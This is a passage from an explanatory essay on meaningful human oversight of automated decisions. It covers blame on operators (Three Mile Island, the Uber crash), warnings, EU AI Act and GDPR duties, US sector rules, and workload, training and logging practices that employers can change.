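The EDPS says operators might have to explain why they rejected an output, but doesn't suggest they explain why they accepted one. If both choices needed a reason, *j* would cancel out. At a minute each, writing reasons for all 10,000 of an office's decisions would take 167 hours. Writing them only for the 1,250 decisions where a warning appeared would take 21 hours and would cover the cases where the operator most needs to think.

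### Who takes the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator often takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water in part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They switched off pumps that the safety system had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

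This override was harmful because the machine had responded correctly. But the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to fix, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

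Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. An operator can deserve some blame and still be given too much. The safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been watching a television programme on her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators found that the company hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention.

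### Does a warning protect the operator or incriminate her?

A reliable water gauge might have prevented the meltdown at Three Mile Island. But if the operators had missed its reading among all the other alarms, they would have looked much worse than they did.

Hindsight makes this problem worse. In the invented system with 1,250 warnings, operators dismissed 820, and 760 of those dismissals (93%) were correct. But an investigator who starts from one of the 60 mistaken dismissals sees a warning on the screen and an operator who ignored it.

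*Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, cites a 1981 American case that shows how a court may reason. Pilots had relied on a flight chart whose drawings were misleading because they used different scales. The chart also gave the correct information in words and figures, which were in effect a defeater for the drawings. A lower court found that the pilots had not been negligent. The appeal court disagreed, because that finding would have excused them for ignoring the words and figures completely. It divided the fault between the pilots and the chart's maker.

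A defeater is more likely to protect an operator if she had time to check it and the authority to act on it. A record of what she saw, and of why she dismissed any warning, also helps. It supports her claim that she had no reason to doubt the output if no warning appeared, and a reviewer can use it to judge her reason if she dismissed one.

Warnings are more likely to be used against an operator when there are too many to check, or when the log shows that a warning appeared but not how long she had to read it. A company that worries about lawsuits may even want to attach a warning to every doubtful output so that it can say it told her. To prevent this, a customer could require the designer to report what share of warnings are genuine and to remove the types that rarely are.

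Aviation offers a model for judging operators fairly. Wagner points to a 2014 EU regulation on reporting safety incidents, which calls for a "just culture" in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. An employer could apply this to a dismissed warning by showing several trained colleagues the same screen for the same amount of time, without telling them the outcome. If most of them would also have dismissed the warning, the employer should change the warning or the working conditions before blaming the operator.

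### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

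These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article expressly requires a system to show evidence against a particular output, so a provider could argue that overall error rates, a warning about automation bias and an override button are enough. But nobody can notice an anomaly in a case without information about that case. Reading the articles to require such information fits the purpose of Article 14 better, though the text doesn't settle the matter.

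The Act also doesn't say how much time an operator must have, or forbid an employer from penalising overrides. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers companies such as delivery apps, goes further. It requires people who oversee automated decisions about workers to have the authority to override those decisions, and it protects these overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

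The General Data Protection Regulation addresses oversight through the rights of the people affected by decisions. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who consents can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. According to guidance from EU data protection regulators that Wagner quotes, a rubber stamp isn't enough to avoid these rules. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available data.

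The EU's Court of Justice closed another way to avoid Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court didn't say exactly how strong that reliance has to be, or how much evidence against the score a bank employee must see before the decision counts as hers. The more effectively an operator can contest a score, the harder it is to argue that the decision draws strongly on it. A bank that gives its staff good defeaters might then tell customers that Article 22, which gives them a right to contest the decision, no longer applies to them.

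### Doctors and insurers in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 14, but it has rules for particular fields. Kluttz and colleagues describe a statute that exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let a doctor "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software to diagnose or treat a patient. The EU imposes a duty, whereas the American rule rewards companies for making their software easier to check. The statute doesn't require the software to show evidence against its recommendation, so a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation and still miss a fact that the software never considered.

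STAT points out that regulators don't scrutinize the tools insurers use to decide on payment the way they scrutinize diagnostic software. But in February 2024, Medicare's administrators told private insurers that they can't end payment for nursing-home care based only on a predicted length of stay. Someone has to reassess the patient's current condition first. This requirement is more specific than Article 14 because it makes the insurer look for evidence that might contradict the prediction. In a case like Walter's, someone would have had to consider the notes, though the requirement doesn't stop the insurer from giving that person a target.

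### Can professions provide the protection?

Kluttz and colleagues think professionals such as doctors and lawyers are well placed to keep automated tools in check. In older expert systems, engineers wrote down rules that other experts could inspect. A system that learns from data may follow rules that nobody chose, and its answers can change over time, so an explanation written in advance is of limited use. Kluttz and colleagues want tools that let professionals question a result as they work, see what would change it, and correct the system with their own knowledge.

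They also want professionals to choose settings that software companies usually fix in advance. Lawyers in large lawsuits use software called predictive coding to find relevant documents. Suppose the software hides every document that scores below 0.7. A lawyer who never sees this cutoff can't object to it. If she has to set it herself, she must think about how many relevant documents she is willing to miss.

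A profession can also give an operator standards that don't come from her employer. A doctor who overrides an insurer's algorithm can appeal to her duty to the patient, while a recruiter has less to appeal to. But naviHealth's medical directors also had professional duties, and Walter still lost coverage. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either a fair or a biased system. They were no more likely to follow the fair system, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Professional standards are therefore unlikely to be enough if an employer can punish people for following them.

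Kluttz and colleagues also describe contestable design as a research agenda, so even a willing employer can't simply buy a proven product.

### What an employer can change

An employer could start by counting checking time as part of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Suppose a benefits official works 400 minutes a day and handles 40 files at 10 minutes each. If one file in eight carries a warning that takes another 20 minutes to check, the average rises to 12.5 minutes, and her quota should fall to 32. If it stays at 40, she can check the warnings only by rushing through other files or working late.

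Training should include examples of the system's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw an automated system fail during training were less prone to automation bias. Airport security staff train on the job with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and immediately shows whether they caught each one. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims, as long as nobody stops a real payment because of one.

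An operator who has only undercutting defeaters needs somewhere to send the case. The EDPS recommends that a second person check critical decisions. That person can review the first decision or, to avoid being influenced by it, judge the case without seeing it. Either way, the office should apply the same rule to overrides and agreements. If only overrides need a second signature, as with the mandatory label on the Allegheny hotline, the operator again has a reason to agree with the machine. The office also has to decide what happens while the case waits. If a family depends on the money, it would usually be better to keep paying.

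Each log entry should record the output, any warnings, the time available, the decision and the reason for it. The office can then look for patterns. If forty officials in one month clear flags on seasonal workers for the same reason, someone should test the system on that group and be able to suspend those flags in the meantime. Some overrides will be mistakes, so before retraining the system on them, the developers should investigate a random sample of the claims, including ones where officials agreed with the system. The officials should also hear the findings so they can learn which of their objections were right.
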